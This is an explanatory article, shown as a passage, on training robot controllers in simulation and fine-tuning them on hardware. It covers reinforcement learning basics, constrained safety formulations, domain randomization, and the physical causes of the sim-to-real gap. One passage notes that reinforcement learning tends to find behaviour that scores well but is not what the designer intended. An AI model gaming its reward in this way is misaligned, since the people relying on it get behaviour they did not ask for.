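# Training Robots in Simulation and Fine-Tuning Them on Hardware: Methods and Safety

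## How a robot learns first in simulation and then on hardware

Simulation-to-hardware training produces a robot controller in two stages. In pre-training, a learning algorithm trains a policy, the controller that maps what the robot senses to its next action, in a simulator, a program that computes how the robot's body would move. In hardware fine-tuning, the same policy is trained further on the physical robot. Some policies work on the robot without further training, which roboticists call zero-shot transfer. Others perform worse on the robot than they did in the simulator. The term "sim-to-real gap" refers both to the mismatch between simulation and hardware and to the resulting loss of performance or safety.

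Both stages use reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. The robot tries something, a formula scores the result, and an algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

### Learning to trot

In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) taught the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot roughly the size of a dog, to walk. Their set-up is simple enough that its parts are easy to see.

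The *state* is what the policy receives at each moment: how far the torso leans, how fast it is moving and turning, the angle and speed of every joint, which feet touch the ground, and the previous command. The *action* is a target angle for each of the twelve joints, which the policy issues 20 times a second. A simpler, lower-level controller converts the difference between target and actual angle into motor torque. The *reward* is a number that scores each step. Here it is 1 while the forward speed is between a target and twice that target, and it decreases linearly outside that range. A small penalty for turning is then subtracted. This reward does not specify a gait, so a designer who wants a trot, in which diagonal pairs of legs move together, has to specify it separately. *SLowRL* (Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues, 2026) does so by giving the policy goals for where and when the feet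 should touch the ground.

An *episode* is one attempt, from a standing start until the robot falls or time runs out. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over an episode, and it counts later rewards for less:

J_r(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, E is the average over many runs, and γ is the *discount factor*, a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99 and 20 steps a second, a reward five seconds (100 steps) away counts about 0.37 times as much as the same reward now, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

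Many of the algorithms in this field train two neural networks together. The *actor* is the policy. The *critic* estimates how much discounted reward will follow if the robot takes a given action in a given state. The critic learns from *transitions*, which are records of single steps that hold the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Suppose the critic values an action at 60. The robot takes it, collects a reward of 1, and reaches a state that the critic values at 50. With a discount factor of 0.99, the updated target is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5, so the algorithm moves the estimate down towards 50.5. It then adjusts the actor towards actions with higher estimates. The actor's performance therefore depends on the critic's accuracy, and a critic trained only in simulation can be wrong about the real robot.

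The *replay buffer* stores past transitions so that the algorithm can learn from each of them many times. Algorithms that reuse old data in this way, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), are called "off-policy". "On-policy" algorithms, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), learn only from data that the current policy has just produced. In *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a review built around their own robot experiments, Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2021) estimate that off-policy methods need about a tenth as much data as on-policy methods. This saving matters a great deal on a robot, though hardly at all in a simulator.

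### Why use both a simulator and a robot

Training a policy from scratch on the robot is slow. Ibarz and colleagues write that a useful gait often takes tens of millions of samples, which can mean months of data collection. An untrained policy also sends noisy commands that jerk and wear the motors, and the robot keeps falling. Falls take up time even when nothing breaks. *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (Ha, Xu and colleagues, 2020) reports that getting the Minitaur, a quadruped of about 7 kg, back up after each fall took more than 12 seconds, longer than an entire attempt at walking.

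Learning from scratch on hardware is no longer always slow, though. In *A Walk in the Park*, the A1 robot learned to walk in about 20 minutes, using roughly 20,000 samples and no simulated data, indoors and on grass, mulch and a hiking trail. Smith and colleagues achieved this partly by restricting each joint to a narrow range around a default pose, which they changed after early trials on the robot because a different pose led to fewer failures. A separate learned policy stood the robot up between attempts. The case against learning from scratch now rests more on the risk of damage and the demands of harder tasks than on training time. Yet in *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, As, Tirumala and colleagues (2026) still expect it to be both highly unsafe and time-consuming.

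A robot can fall in a simulator without breaking anything, and it can practice much faster than in real time. One earlier controller for the A1 robot used 1.2 billion samples, equivalent to about four and a half months of walking, which a suitable simulator can produce in a day.

Whether simulation alone is enough depends on the task. According to Ibarz and colleagues, a policy trained in simulation usually does not work well on the real robot unless engineers take special measures. As and colleagues used one such measure, randomly varying the physics across 8,192 simulated environments, to train a walking policy for the Unitree Go1. The policy worked well on the real robot without further training, so for their fine-tuning experiments they had to weaken it deliberately by narrowing the range of speeds the robot practised in simulation. They did not need to do this for their other two machines,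 whose policies already made errors on hardware. A robot arm reached for a cube but often failed to grasp and lift it, and a model race car overshot its parking spot.

### The pipeline from start to finish

In *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning*, Smith, Kew and colleagues (2021) ran the whole sequence, from simulation to hardware, on an A1 robot. One of the robot's gaits was a pace, in which both legs on one side swing forward together.

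They first trained the robot in a simulator, on flat ground, to imitate motion-capture data of a pacing dog. The reward was higher the more closely the robot's pose matched the dog's at each instant, with half the weight on joint angles. They trained separate policies for pacing forward and backward. A third policy learned to get up after the simulator dropped the robot from about half a metre with its torso at a random angle.

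When training moved from simulation to the robot, the researchers kept the trained networks but emptied the replay buffers, because real-world physics might differ considerably from the simulator's. They then ran the unchanged policy on the robot for 5,000 steps, about two and a half minutes at 33 steps a second, to collect some real transitions for the buffer. Training then resumed with the same algorithm. For each attempt, the system chose forward or backward pacing, whichever led towards the middle of the practice area. It ran an episode, computed the reward from the robot's own sensors, ran the get-up policy and updated the networks.

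On a lawn, the robot hardly moved forwards under the policy trained in simulation, and it tended to trip and fall under the backward policy. With fine-tuning, it paced steadily in both directions after less than two hours of operation. A sidestepping policy made the robot twitch violently and fall on carpet, memory foam and a doormat with crevices. Fine-tuning fixed this on each surface in less than two and a half hours, including battery changes and malfunctions. A person still had to carry the robot back when it strayed. The get-up policy worked every time on every surface without fine-tuning.

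Both halves of this pipeline existed before 2021. Reinforcement learning on physical robots dates from the 1990s. In 2004, Nate Kohl and Peter Stone used it to tune the walk of Sony's AIBO robot dog, and Russ Tedrake and colleagues used it on a machine that could already walk with its controller switched off. These early systems adjusted a few parameters in a simple controller. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues trained an entire neural-network controller for walking on a Minitaur robot in about two hours, without a simulator. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) reports that this took 160,000 steps, or about 400 episodes. That same year, other researchers transferred controllers trained in simulation to legged robots with little or no real-world practice. The 2021 system combined the two approaches to learn agile gaits,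 with automatic recovery from falls and no external cameras.

### What "safe" means

In most of this work, safety means the robot does not damage itself. Daneshmand and colleagues count falls, collisions and joints forced past their limits. Ha and colleagues limit the torso's tilt to 15 degrees of pitch and 30 degrees of roll because falls easily damage the motors.

The standard formal version is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It adds a second score to the reward, a cost c that is never negative, and a budget d. In the form that Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use, the problem is to

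maximize J_r(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to J_c(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t. Since cost has its own line, a policy cannot make up for dangerous behaviour by walking faster.

The trotting robot now incurs a cost of 1 for every step in which its torso tilts past the limit, and its budget is 2. As before, γ = 0.99 and there are 20 steps a second. Here are three invented policies.

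| Policy | Behaviour | Expected discounted cost | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | In 1 run out of 10, stumbles at the start and stays past the limit for 15 steps; otherwise never | 0.10 × 13.99 = 1.40 | Yes |
| B | In every run, wobbles past the limit for the first 3 steps | 2.97 | No |
| C | In 35 runs out of 100, stumbles five seconds in and stays past the limit for 15 steps | 0.35 × 5.12 = 1.79 | Yes |

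Policy A counts as safe under the CMDP, but in one run in ten the robot tilts too far for three quarters of a second, which may well be a fall. Policy B exceeds the budget even though the robot only wobbles. Policy C is the worst of the three by any ordinary standard, but it stays within the budget because discounting shrinks the cost of late events.

A budget on expected cost limits how often high-cost runs can occur. Because cost is never negative, a policy with an expected discounted cost of at most 2 can reach a discounted cost of 10 or more in at most a fifth of its runs. Only a budget of zero rules out high-cost runs entirely.

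Ha and colleagues use a different form of constraint on their Minitaur, but it is also an average. At every step, the expected margin between the robot's tilt and the limit must be at least zero. If nine runs in ten are 10 degrees within the limit and the tenth is 75 degrees past it, the average margin is still positive. Their algorithm adds this margin to the reward with a weight that it raises when the robot tilts too much and lowers when the tilt is within the limit. In simulated comparisons, a robot trained this way still fell about 40 times while learning to walk, compared with more than 100 times without the constraint.

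A limit never to be crossed is a stricter demand. It applies to each run separately, so good runs cannot pay for bad ones. Engineers usually pursue it with a safety filter, a rule or network that checks the robot at every step and hands control to a cautious fallback policy when trouble is near. Daneshmand and colleagues set limits on pitch and roll by hand and trained a fallback that returns the robot to a stable stance. Such a filter aims at "never" without guaranteeing it. When they fine-tuned all the weights of a deliberately fragile trotting policy, the filter and fallback cut the average number of failures from 14.25 to 7.5. (The trotting runs seem to have taken place in a second simulator, since the hardware results cover only jumping.)

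Neither of these tilt limits protects people nearby, because a robot can keep its torso level while walking into someone. Evidence that a policy falls less often therefore doesn't show that the robot is safe to stand next to. In principle, a CMDP could assign a cost to coming too close to a person, but the robot would have to detect the person first, and both A1 systems above sensed only the robot's own body. In practice, a human supervisor keeps watch.

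It also matters whether the robot must be safe during training or only afterward. A finished policy may satisfy its constraint even if the robot fell many times while learning it. Those falls are harmless in a simulator, but on hardware they damage the robot. Wendl and colleagues therefore require the expected cost to stay within budget in every training episode, though they allow the robot to walk poorly while it learns. Even under this requirement, stumbles add up: if each of 400 training episodes were as "safe" as policy A, the robot would stumble about 40 times before it finished learning. Conversely, a fallback that catches every stumble keeps training safe, but the policy underneath may still be prone to stumbling, so the robot has not been shown to be safe once the fallback is removed.

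Pre-training could avoid much of this if the robot does its falling in simulation and already behaves cautiously when it moves to hardware. The evidence so far is mixed on whether safe behaviour learned in simulation holds on the robot or must be learned again. The get-up policy that Smith and colleagues trained in 2021 worked on surfaces it had never encountered. But Daneshmand and colleagues found that learning the boundary of the safe region only in simulation was often ineffective, because the estimates of a critic trained there are inaccurate for real contact with the ground, so they defined the boundary by hand.

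## Pre-training in simulation

Engineers give a policy weeks or months of practice in a short time by simulating thousands of copies of the robot at once on a graphics processor (GPU), which does the same arithmetic on many numbers in parallel. All the copies run the same policy, but they start in different positions, receive different commands, and fall at different times.

### Thousands of robots on one chip

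Older simulators ran on the computer's main processor and sent their results to the GPU, which trained the neural networks. Copying the data back and forth took up much of the time. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the copying by running both the physics and the learning on one GPU, with NVIDIA's simulator Isaac Gym. Its successor is Isaac Lab. NVIDIA's technical report *Isaac Lab* (2025) sets out what happens at each control step, which is roughly this:

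1. The policy takes in the states of all the robots as one large table, with a row per robot, and computes an action for every row.
2. The simulator turns the actions into motor torques and advances the physics by several small time steps.
3. The program works out which robots have fallen or run out of time, and computes every robot's reward.
4. It returns those robots to a starting state while the others carry on.
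5. It computes the new states, and the cycle begins again.

After a set number of steps, the learning algorithm updates the policy with the transitions from all the robots. The batch size is the number of robots times the number of steps each one takes. With 4,000 robots and 25 steps each, a batch holds 100,000 transitions. At 50 steps a second, the batch covers half a second of walking per robot, or 33 minutes in total. Rudin and colleagues trained for 1,500 updates, which at this batch size comes to about 35 days of walking.

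Adding robots helps only up to a point. With a fixed batch size, more robots means fewer steps for each. PPO performed poorly when Rudin and colleagues used fewer than 25 consecutive steps per robot, because it evaluates an action partly by the rewards over the steps that follow. With too few robots, however, the samples are nearly identical, because consecutive steps of one walk resemble each other.

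Training also has to distinguish episodes that end in a fall from those that end at the 20-second time limit. A robot that falls receives no further reward, but one still walking well at the time limit would have continued to receive it. A critic that treats both endings alike learns to undervalue good walking. Rudin and colleagues therefore added the critic's own estimate of the missing future reward whenever an episode timed out.

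"Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes training ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to walk on flat ground in under four minutes, and on slopes, stairs and obstacles in 20 minutes. Earlier controllers for rough terrain took 12 to 120 hours to train. To help the robots learn hard terrain, the program moved each one to a harder patch once it had crossed its current one, and to an easier patch if it covered less than half the distance its commanded speed required. The height of the stair steps increased with difficulty from 5 cm to 20 cm.

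Other current simulators are about as fast. Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025) used *MuJoCo Playground*, their open-source package of simulated robots and training code, to train a Unitree Go1 to walk on flat ground within five minutes on two consumer GPUs. Two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and Booster T1, took under 30 minutes. On one data-centre GPU, the Go1's flat-ground training ran at about 417,000 steps a second, so each second of computing gave the robots more than two hours of practice.

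These rates fall when the physics is harder to compute. Simulation of the Berkeley Humanoid, a small two-legged robot, slowed from about 120,000 steps a second on flat ground to 30,000 on rough ground. In MuJoCo Playground, the computation grows with the number of contacts that could occur in a scene, even if few of them do. Cameras also slow the simulation, because the GPU has to draw an image for each robot. Without cameras, Isaac Lab reached more than 1.6 million steps a second on a drawer-opening task, using eight GPUs and 16,384 simulated arms.

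Training time matters because designers rarely get the reward right on the first attempt. Zakka and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning is good at finding behaviour that scores well but is not what the designer wanted. The designer then changes the reward and trains again, often many times.

### Discarding data or keeping it

PPO has been the usual algorithm for this kind of training. It runs the current policy to collect a batch of data, compares the outcome of each action with the critic's prediction, and makes the actions that did better than predicted more likely. It also limits how far one update can move the policy. Because PPO is on-policy, it then discards the batch, which is a minor drawback in a simulator, where new data is quick to generate.

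SAC can reuse old transitions from its replay buffer because its critic scores a given action in a given state, regardless of which policy chose it. The actor tends to favor actions whose value the critic overestimates, so standard SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. SAC also rewards the policy for acting somewhat randomly, which keeps the robot trying alternatives.

For years SAC was slow and unstable when training with thousands of simulated robots. Antonin Raffin's post *Getting SAC to Work on a Massive Parallel Simulator* attributes part of this to overlooked details in how researchers set up tasks and implement the algorithms. One such detail is the range of actions the policy can choose from. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) sets this range for each joint using the distance between the joint's default position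 and its mechanical limit. With this and other changes, its versions of SAC and TD3, a related off-policy algorithm, trained two humanoids to walk in 15 minutes on a single consumer GPU, much faster than PPO. *FastTD3* (2025) had already reported faster humanoid training than PPO in both Isaac Lab and MuJoCo Playground.

SAC's advantage over PPO depends on the robot. In *FlashSAC*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared their own variant of SAC with PPO on more than 60 tasks. Their variant showed large gains over PPO on humanoids and many-fingered hands, but performed about as well as PPO on simpler machines such as quadrupeds. A team that only wants a quadruped to walk, and won't train it further on hardware, has little reason to switch from PPO.

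Reusing data matters more during fine-tuning on hardware, where data is slower to collect. A single robot running at 50 steps a second would need 33 minutes to collect the 100,000 transitions in the batch above. PPO would discard them after one round of updates, while SAC could keep learning from them for the rest of the experiment. It is possible to pre-train with PPO and switch to SAC for fine-tuning, but PPO leaves no stored transitions for SAC to use. SAC's critic also has to be trained from scratch, because it evaluates actions as well as states, and PPO's critic normally evaluates only states.

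For this reason, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used SAC for both stages in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning*. Their humanoid policy trained in under an hour on one consumer GPU and walked on the real robot without further training. A search for good settings, which took about ten hours, had cut training time from seven hours to half an hour. They ran their fine-tuning experiments mainly in a second simulator, so the fine-tuning results are weaker evidence about hardware.

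SAC does not improve the first transfer to hardware. When As and colleagues trained policies for an arm, a quadruped and a race car with both algorithms, the two did equally well in simulation. On the real robots, both initially fell well short of what SAC achieved after fine-tuning.

### How often to update

The update-to-data ratio (UTD) is the number of times the algorithm updates the critic for each transition it collects. Popular SAC programs make one update per simulated control step, which gives a ratio of 1 with one robot. With 8,192 robots and the same settings, the program collects 8,192 transitions between updates, so the ratio drops to 1/8,192. Over 100 million transitions, the critic then gets only about 12,200 updates, which leaves both it and the actor that learns from it undertrained. According to As and colleagues, the effect is negligible with about ten environments and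 severe with about a thousand.

| Set-up | Simulated robots | Updates per simulator step | New transitions per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular SAC code, few robots | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| The same code, many robots | 8,192 | 1 | 8,192 |
| As and colleagues, highest setting tried on the Go1 | 8,192 | 128 | 64 |
| Kim and colleagues | 1,024 | 2 | 512 |

The remedy is to make more updates as the number of robots grows. As and colleagues tried between 4 and 128 updates per simulator step, with five training runs at each setting. More updates improved performance up to a point that depended on the task, then mostly added computing time. They needed far fewer than one update per transition.

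Kim and colleagues argue for fewer but larger updates. A critic learns from targets that contain its own predictions, so each update can feed earlier errors back into the network, and frequent updates can make them grow. They therefore made only two updates per 1,024 new transitions, but drew 2,048 stored transitions for each, so that an average transition was still used about four times. They also used networks at least five times the usual size, a buffer of up to 10 million transitions, and limits on the size of the networks' internal values. The update ratio therefore means little without the batch and network sizes. In a more conventional set-up with 1,024 robots, Huang and colleagues found that raising the ratio from 1 to 10 updates, apparently per simulator step, made learning more efficient, but they caution that this may not hold elsewhere.

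A far higher ratio of updates to transitions makes sense on the robot, where transitions are scarce. As et al. made about one update per transition on the real Go1 and five on the arm and the car.

### Domain randomization

A simulator needs exact values for the floor's friction, the mass of each part and the delay before a motor responds, but engineers rarely know them. Domain randomization picks these values at random, so the policy trains on many slightly different robots and floors.

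For their walking robots, Zakka and colleagues randomized ground friction, payload mass, the centre of mass of the robot's parts, the inertia that the motors add to the joints, and calibration errors in the joint angles. They also added noise to all sensor readings. Seo and colleagues varied the delay before an action takes effect and the gains of the low-level controller that turns target angles into torque. Rudin and colleagues gave each robot a random friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25 and shoved the robot every ten seconds, changing its speed by up to 1 m/s in each horizontal direction. For a camera-guided arm, As and colleagues varied the lighting, the image brightness, the floor colour and the camera's position.

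Let ξ stand for one complete set of drawn values and μ for the distribution that the engineers draw from. The policy then has to

maximize E_{ξ∼μ}[ J_r(π; ξ) ] ≈ (1/N) · [ J_r(π; ξ₁) + … + J_r(π; ξ_N) ]

where J_r(π; ξ) is the expected total reward in the simulator with values ξ, and N is the number of simulators drawn. In parallel training, each simulated robot can have its own ξ, so the average costs almost nothing extra to compute.

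The choice of μ determines how cautious the policy becomes. Suppose a fast gait scores 100 on a floor with good grip and 20 on a slippery floor, while a careful gait scores 70 on both. If half the simulated floors are slippery, the fast gait averages 60 and training favours the careful one. If one floor in ten is slippery, the fast gait averages 92 and training favours it instead. A robot that will only walk on carpet loses 30 points if it is trained on the first distribution, while a robot trained on the second scores only 20 whenever it meets a wet floor.

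A policy with memory can partly avoid this trade-off. If the robot's feet slipped a moment ago, the policy can infer that the floor is slippery and slow the robot down. A policy that receives only the present state often cannot identify the floor, so it must use one gait on every floor.

Wide randomization also makes the task harder to learn. Seo and colleagues write that it can raise humanoid training time back to several hours, and in their tests PPO struggled when the robot was shoved every one to three seconds. As, Qu and colleagues (2025) found in *SPiDR* that policies trained to stay within a safety limit on average across randomized simulators often exceed it in reality. Their method penalizes the policy wherever the simulators' predictions of what happens next differ, which may keep the robot away from behaviour that is both safe and rewarding.

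The number of simulators in the average also matters. As and colleagues trained one Go1 policy in 8,192 randomized environments and another in only 128. The two performed about equally well in simulation. The first also transferred well to the physical robot, but the second was less stable there and earned much less reward.

One possible reason is that more simulated robots cover more combinations of physical properties. Suppose that seven properties can each be low or high, which gives 128 combinations, and that each robot keeps its values throughout training. A random draw of 128 robots would miss about 47 of the combinations, while with 8,192 robots each combination would appear about 64 times. The comparison by As and colleagues did not test this explanation, and extra robots also make the data in each update more varied, which might help by itself. The comparison covers one robot and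 one task, so 8,192 is not a general threshold. It does show that two policies with nearly the same simulated score can differ considerably in how steadily the real robot walks.

### Teachers that know more than the robot can

A simulator provides the exact friction of the floor, the force on each foot and the position of an object hidden behind the gripper. This information makes a task much easier to learn, but the real robot usually lacks it, so researchers often train in two steps. They first use reinforcement learning to train a *teacher* policy that has access to this "privileged" information. Then they train a *student* to imitate the teacher using only what the robot's own sensors supply, such as joint angles or camera images.

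If the student trained only on recordings of the teacher, its training data would lack the states that follow its own mistakes. A common procedure called DAgger collects these states by letting the student act. For every state the student reaches, the teacher provides the action it would have taken, and the program adds the state and action to the student's training data.

A student cannot copy everything its teacher does. A teacher that always knows where the cube is never searches for it, so the student doesn't learn to search when it loses sight of the cube. *Isaac Lab* describes the resulting drop in performance as an information gap, most pronounced when objects block the camera's view, and notes that policies trained directly from images sometimes learn to move around to see better. Training directly from images has become practical for simple tasks. Zakka and colleagues took ten minutes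 to train an arm, restricted to moving in a vertical plane, to pick up a block using small colour images. The real arm succeeded in all 12 trials.

Teacher-student training complicates hardware fine-tuning because imitation produces an actor but no critic. The teacher's critic is little help, since it needs inputs that the robot cannot measure. The problem is milder when only the critic has privileged information. In their work on walking, Zakka and colleagues gave the critics noise-free states, contact forces and the forces of the simulated shoves. No ordinary robot can sense all of these, so continuing to train such a critic on hardware requires estimating the missing inputs or training a critic without them.

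### What pre-training hands over

Pre-training can produce more than a policy for use in the hardware stage. Each item in the table below was learned or recorded in simulation, so it reflects the errors in the simulated physics.

| Item | Its use on the robot | The error it may carry |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Chooses the first real actions | Movements that rely on simulated grip, contact or motor response |
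| Critic, with its slowly updated copy (the target network) | Tells the actor which actions to favour | Predictions of reward that hold only in the simulator |
| Replay buffer | Supplies transitions before the robot has collected many | Next states that the real robot would not reach |
| Optimizer state | Sets the size and direction of the next changes to the networks | Averages of past updates computed from simulated data |
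| Fallback policy | Takes over when trouble is near | Recoveries that work only with simulated contact |

Errors in the critic are harder to spot than errors in the actor. A bad action is visible as soon as the robot stumbles, but an inflated value estimate stays hidden until the actor learns to prefer the overvalued action. The estimate can be wrong even in a familiar state, because a robot standing exactly as it did in the simulator may still slip on the next step.

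The optimizer state is easy to overlook. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps running averages based on the recent gradients for each network weight and uses them to scale the next update. If a program loads the networks but resets these averages, the first updates on hardware are based on very few samples. The recipe for stable fine-tuning from As and colleagues includes restoring the optimizer and target network. They also keep old transitions where they can and phase them out as real ones arrive, whereas Smith and colleagues emptied the buffers of their A1.

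Huang and colleagues also transfer a *world model*, which predicts the robot's next state from its current state and action. They saved every transition from SAC's training and later trained the model on them. Standard equations of motion cover the robot's masses and geometry, and a neural network adds contact forces and friction losses. The equations should hold on the real robot if the engineers have measured it well. The network learned from simulated contact, so it has to be corrected with real data.

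A fallback policy leaves less room for correction because it has to work the first time the robot needs it. The get-up policy of Smith and colleagues worked the first time, but it started from robots that had already fallen. A fallback meant to prevent a fall has only a fraction of a second to act, and simulated contact must match real contact during that time.

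## Where the simulator and the robot differ

When a policy trained in simulation runs on the robot, the same command can move a joint further or later than it did in the simulator.

### Physical causes

Contact is the hardest part to simulate. When a foot lands or a gripper closes, large forces appear within milliseconds, and their size depends on how rubber, carpet or cardboard deforms. Fast simulators replace most of this detail with a friction coefficient, which limits the sideways force on a foot to the coefficient times the force pressing the foot down. A foot that presses down with 100 N can push sideways with up to 80 N on a floor with a coefficient of 0.8, but only 40 N if the coefficient is 0.4. A gait that needs 60 N of sideways force at every step works at the higher coefficient but fails at the lower one.

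Friction also acts inside the joints, where engineers can measure it more easily. *Towards bridging the gap* (Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, 2025) found that ANYmal's joints resist motion with roughly 5 N·m of torque per rad/s of speed. At 2 rad/s, overcoming this resistance takes about a ninth of a joint's maximum torque. By contrast, *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (Dao and Fern, 2026) started with a simulation of the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, that included no joint friction.

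Motors are another source of error. How quickly a joint reaches its target angle depends on the motor's torque and the leg's inertia. On Tytan, a 52 kg four-legged robot built at ETH Zurich, Bjelonic and colleagues had to add about four times as much inertia to one simulated hip joint as they had calculated from its motor. They attribute this partly to design files that underestimate the thigh's inertia. When they trained an ANYmal policy on the design files alone, without a motor model, the robot lost control about three seconds into a forward walk and a crane had to catch it. Even with a good model, ANYmal ran at about 4 m/s in simulation but only 3 m/s on hardware, because its battery could not supply more than 32 A.

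Commands also take time to arrive. Bjelonic and colleagues estimated a delay of 7.5 ms on both ANYmal and Tytan. At ANYmal's top joint speed of 8.5 rad/s, a joint turns about 3.7 degrees in that time.

Motor electronics often smooth the measured joint speed to suppress sensor noise, which adds to the delay. According to Bjelonic and colleagues, some of these filters remove changes faster than 25 Hz. A simple filter of this kind makes the speed reading lag by about 6 ms. Other sensor errors, such as a miscalibrated joint angle, stay constant, so they do not average out like the fresh random noise that a simulator usually adds at every step.

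Camera images also differ between the simulator and the robot. Xue, He and colleagues (2025), in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to open doors using a colour camera. The policy opened 5% of lever-handled pull doors when trained without visual variety, and about 81% when trained with random textures and lighting. These tests apparently took place in simulation with textures not used in training, so a change in appearance was enough to make the policy trained without variety fail on most doors.

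The robot changes as it works. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, found that the Go2's motors take tens of minutes to reach a steady temperature. An extra 10 W of heat warms a motor by about half a degree in 20 seconds, but by about 20 degrees if the robot keeps walking. A 20-second simulated episode therefore contains almost no warming, even if the simulator models heat. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.4% per degree, so near the Go2's shutdown temperature of 86 °C the motor windings have roughly a quarter more resistance than in a cool room, and the same voltage drives less current through them. As the battery drains, its voltage falls, which also reduces the current and lowers the top speed of the joints. Over weeks, gears loosen and rubber feet wear smooth. Bjelonic and colleagues name temperature and ageing as limits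 of their method but did not measure either effect, so the size of these slow changes is less certain than that of delay or joint friction.

### How small errors grow

Each step starts where the last one ended, so a small error at every step can add up to a large one. In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured this by recording a simulated G1 in one NVIDIA simulator and replaying the same commands in another. After a quarter of a second, the robot's body parts were on average 19.5 mm from their recorded positions. The average error grew to 33 mm after half a second and 81 mm after one second.

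A replay has no feedback, whereas a policy corrects part of the error at every step. How well this works depends on whether the robot stays in states that the policy has practised. Suppose a policy runs at 50 steps a second and removes a tenth of any deviation at each step, while the mismatch between simulator and robot adds a fixed error δ. Suppose also that training covered deviations of up to 30 mm. Beyond that, the policy's corrections no longer help, and the deviation grows by 5% a step, like the lean of a toppling body:

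eₜ₊₁ = 0.9 eₜ + δ while eₜ ≤ 30 mm

eₜ₊₁ = 1.05 eₜ + δ once eₜ > 30 mm

| Error added per step (δ) | Deviation after 0.2 s | After 0.5 s | After 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 7 mm | 9 mm | 10 mm |
| 4 mm | 26 mm | 110 mm | 562 mm |

With an error of 1 mm per step, the deviation levels off at 10 mm. With an error of 4 mm, it would level off at 40 mm if the robot stayed within the states it practised in, but after 14 steps the deviation passes 30 mm and the robot leaves those states. The deviation after one second is more than 50 times as large as with the 1 mm error.

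Real policies behave badly in unfamiliar states. Simulated episodes usually end when the robot falls, so the policy gets little practice in positions from which it cannot recover. Dao and Fern report that its commands in these positions are extremely noisy and inconsistent. The simulator is also less reliable there, because engineers mostly check it against recordings of robots that stayed upright. Both problems particularly affect a fallback policy, which has to take over just as the robot is leaving familiar states.

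### Three policies that failed on hardware

The three machines that As and colleagues tested lost performance for different reasons. Their Franka arm located a cube in a 64 × 64 pixel greyscale image. They blame its failed grasps on contact between gripper and cube that the simulator did not model, and on differences between rendered and real images. They did not test the two causes separately, which they could have done by giving the policy the cube's true position instead of the image. The randomization they describe changed only how the scene looked, so the arm probably had little practice with unexpected contact.

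The race car overshot its parking spot because the simulator modelled the tyres inaccurately once the car began to drift. Feedback can only partly correct the overshoot, because grip also limits how hard the car can brake. A car that stops within 2 m in simulation needs 2.5 m if the real tyres grip 20% less. The policy earned its parking bonus only within 0.3 m of the goal, so a car that starts braking at the usual point would stop too far away to earn it.

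The Go1 failed more because of its training than because of the simulator. As and colleagues had cut the highest forward speed in pre-training from 1.5 to 0.5 m/s. The unrestricted policy had transferred well, presumably because walking faster had given it practice with larger wobbles. It is hard to tell how much of the restricted policy's failure came from differences between simulated and real physics. As and colleagues write that the real robot received the same narrow range of commands as the simulated one, but they also say that fine-tuning made it more robust to commands it had not met in simulation.

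### Correcting the simulator

Engineers can narrow the gap without training the policy on the robot. They record how the robot moves, then adjust the simulator until it reproduces the recording. System identification does this by searching for the physical constants θ that give the closest match:

θ* = argmin_θ Σₜ ‖ qₜ(real) − qₜ(simulated with θ) ‖²

Here qₜ is the vector of joint angles at time t. Bjelonic and colleagues suspended each robot and swung all of its joints back and forth at a rising frequency, typically for 20 to 40 seconds. They replayed the same commands in 4,096 simulations with different sets of constants, kept the sets that best matched the robot's motion, drew new candidates near them, and repeated this for 10 to 24 hours. For a robot with 12 joints, the method fits 49 constants: four for each joint (added inertia, two kinds of friction and an offset in the angle) and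 one shared delay.

Policies trained in the fitted simulators walked on the real robots without further training. Bjelonic and colleagues did not randomize the fitted constants, though they still varied ground friction and pushed the simulated robots. The legs never touched the ground during the recordings, so an accurate model of the joints was enough for walking, even with an approximate model of contact.

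A neural network trained on recordings can also replace the motor equations. Bjelonic and colleagues compared their method with the network that ANYmal's manufacturer uses. Both produced policies that walked at about 0.85 m/s when told to walk at 1 m/s. With the robot suspended, the fitted constants reproduced its movements more closely, while the network was off by about 5 degrees at one joint. An earlier version of the network, from 2019, needed about four minutes of data from torque sensors, which many robots lack.

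Fitting constants corrects only the kinds of error that engineers have thought to include. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) lists nonlinear friction, contact and changes in motor temperature among the errors that remain. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a network to correct the simulator by changing the commands that enter it:

sₜ₊₁ = f_sim(sₜ, aₜ + Δ(sₜ, aₜ))

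where f_sim is the simulator and Δ is the learned correction, which they call a delta action. The method has four steps:

1. The pre-trained policy controls the real robot while motion-capture cameras and onboard sensors record its movement.
2. The simulated robot starts from a recorded state and receives the recorded command plus a correction. The network earns more reward the closer the next state comes to the recorded one.
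3. The researchers freeze the correction and train the policy further in the corrected simulator.
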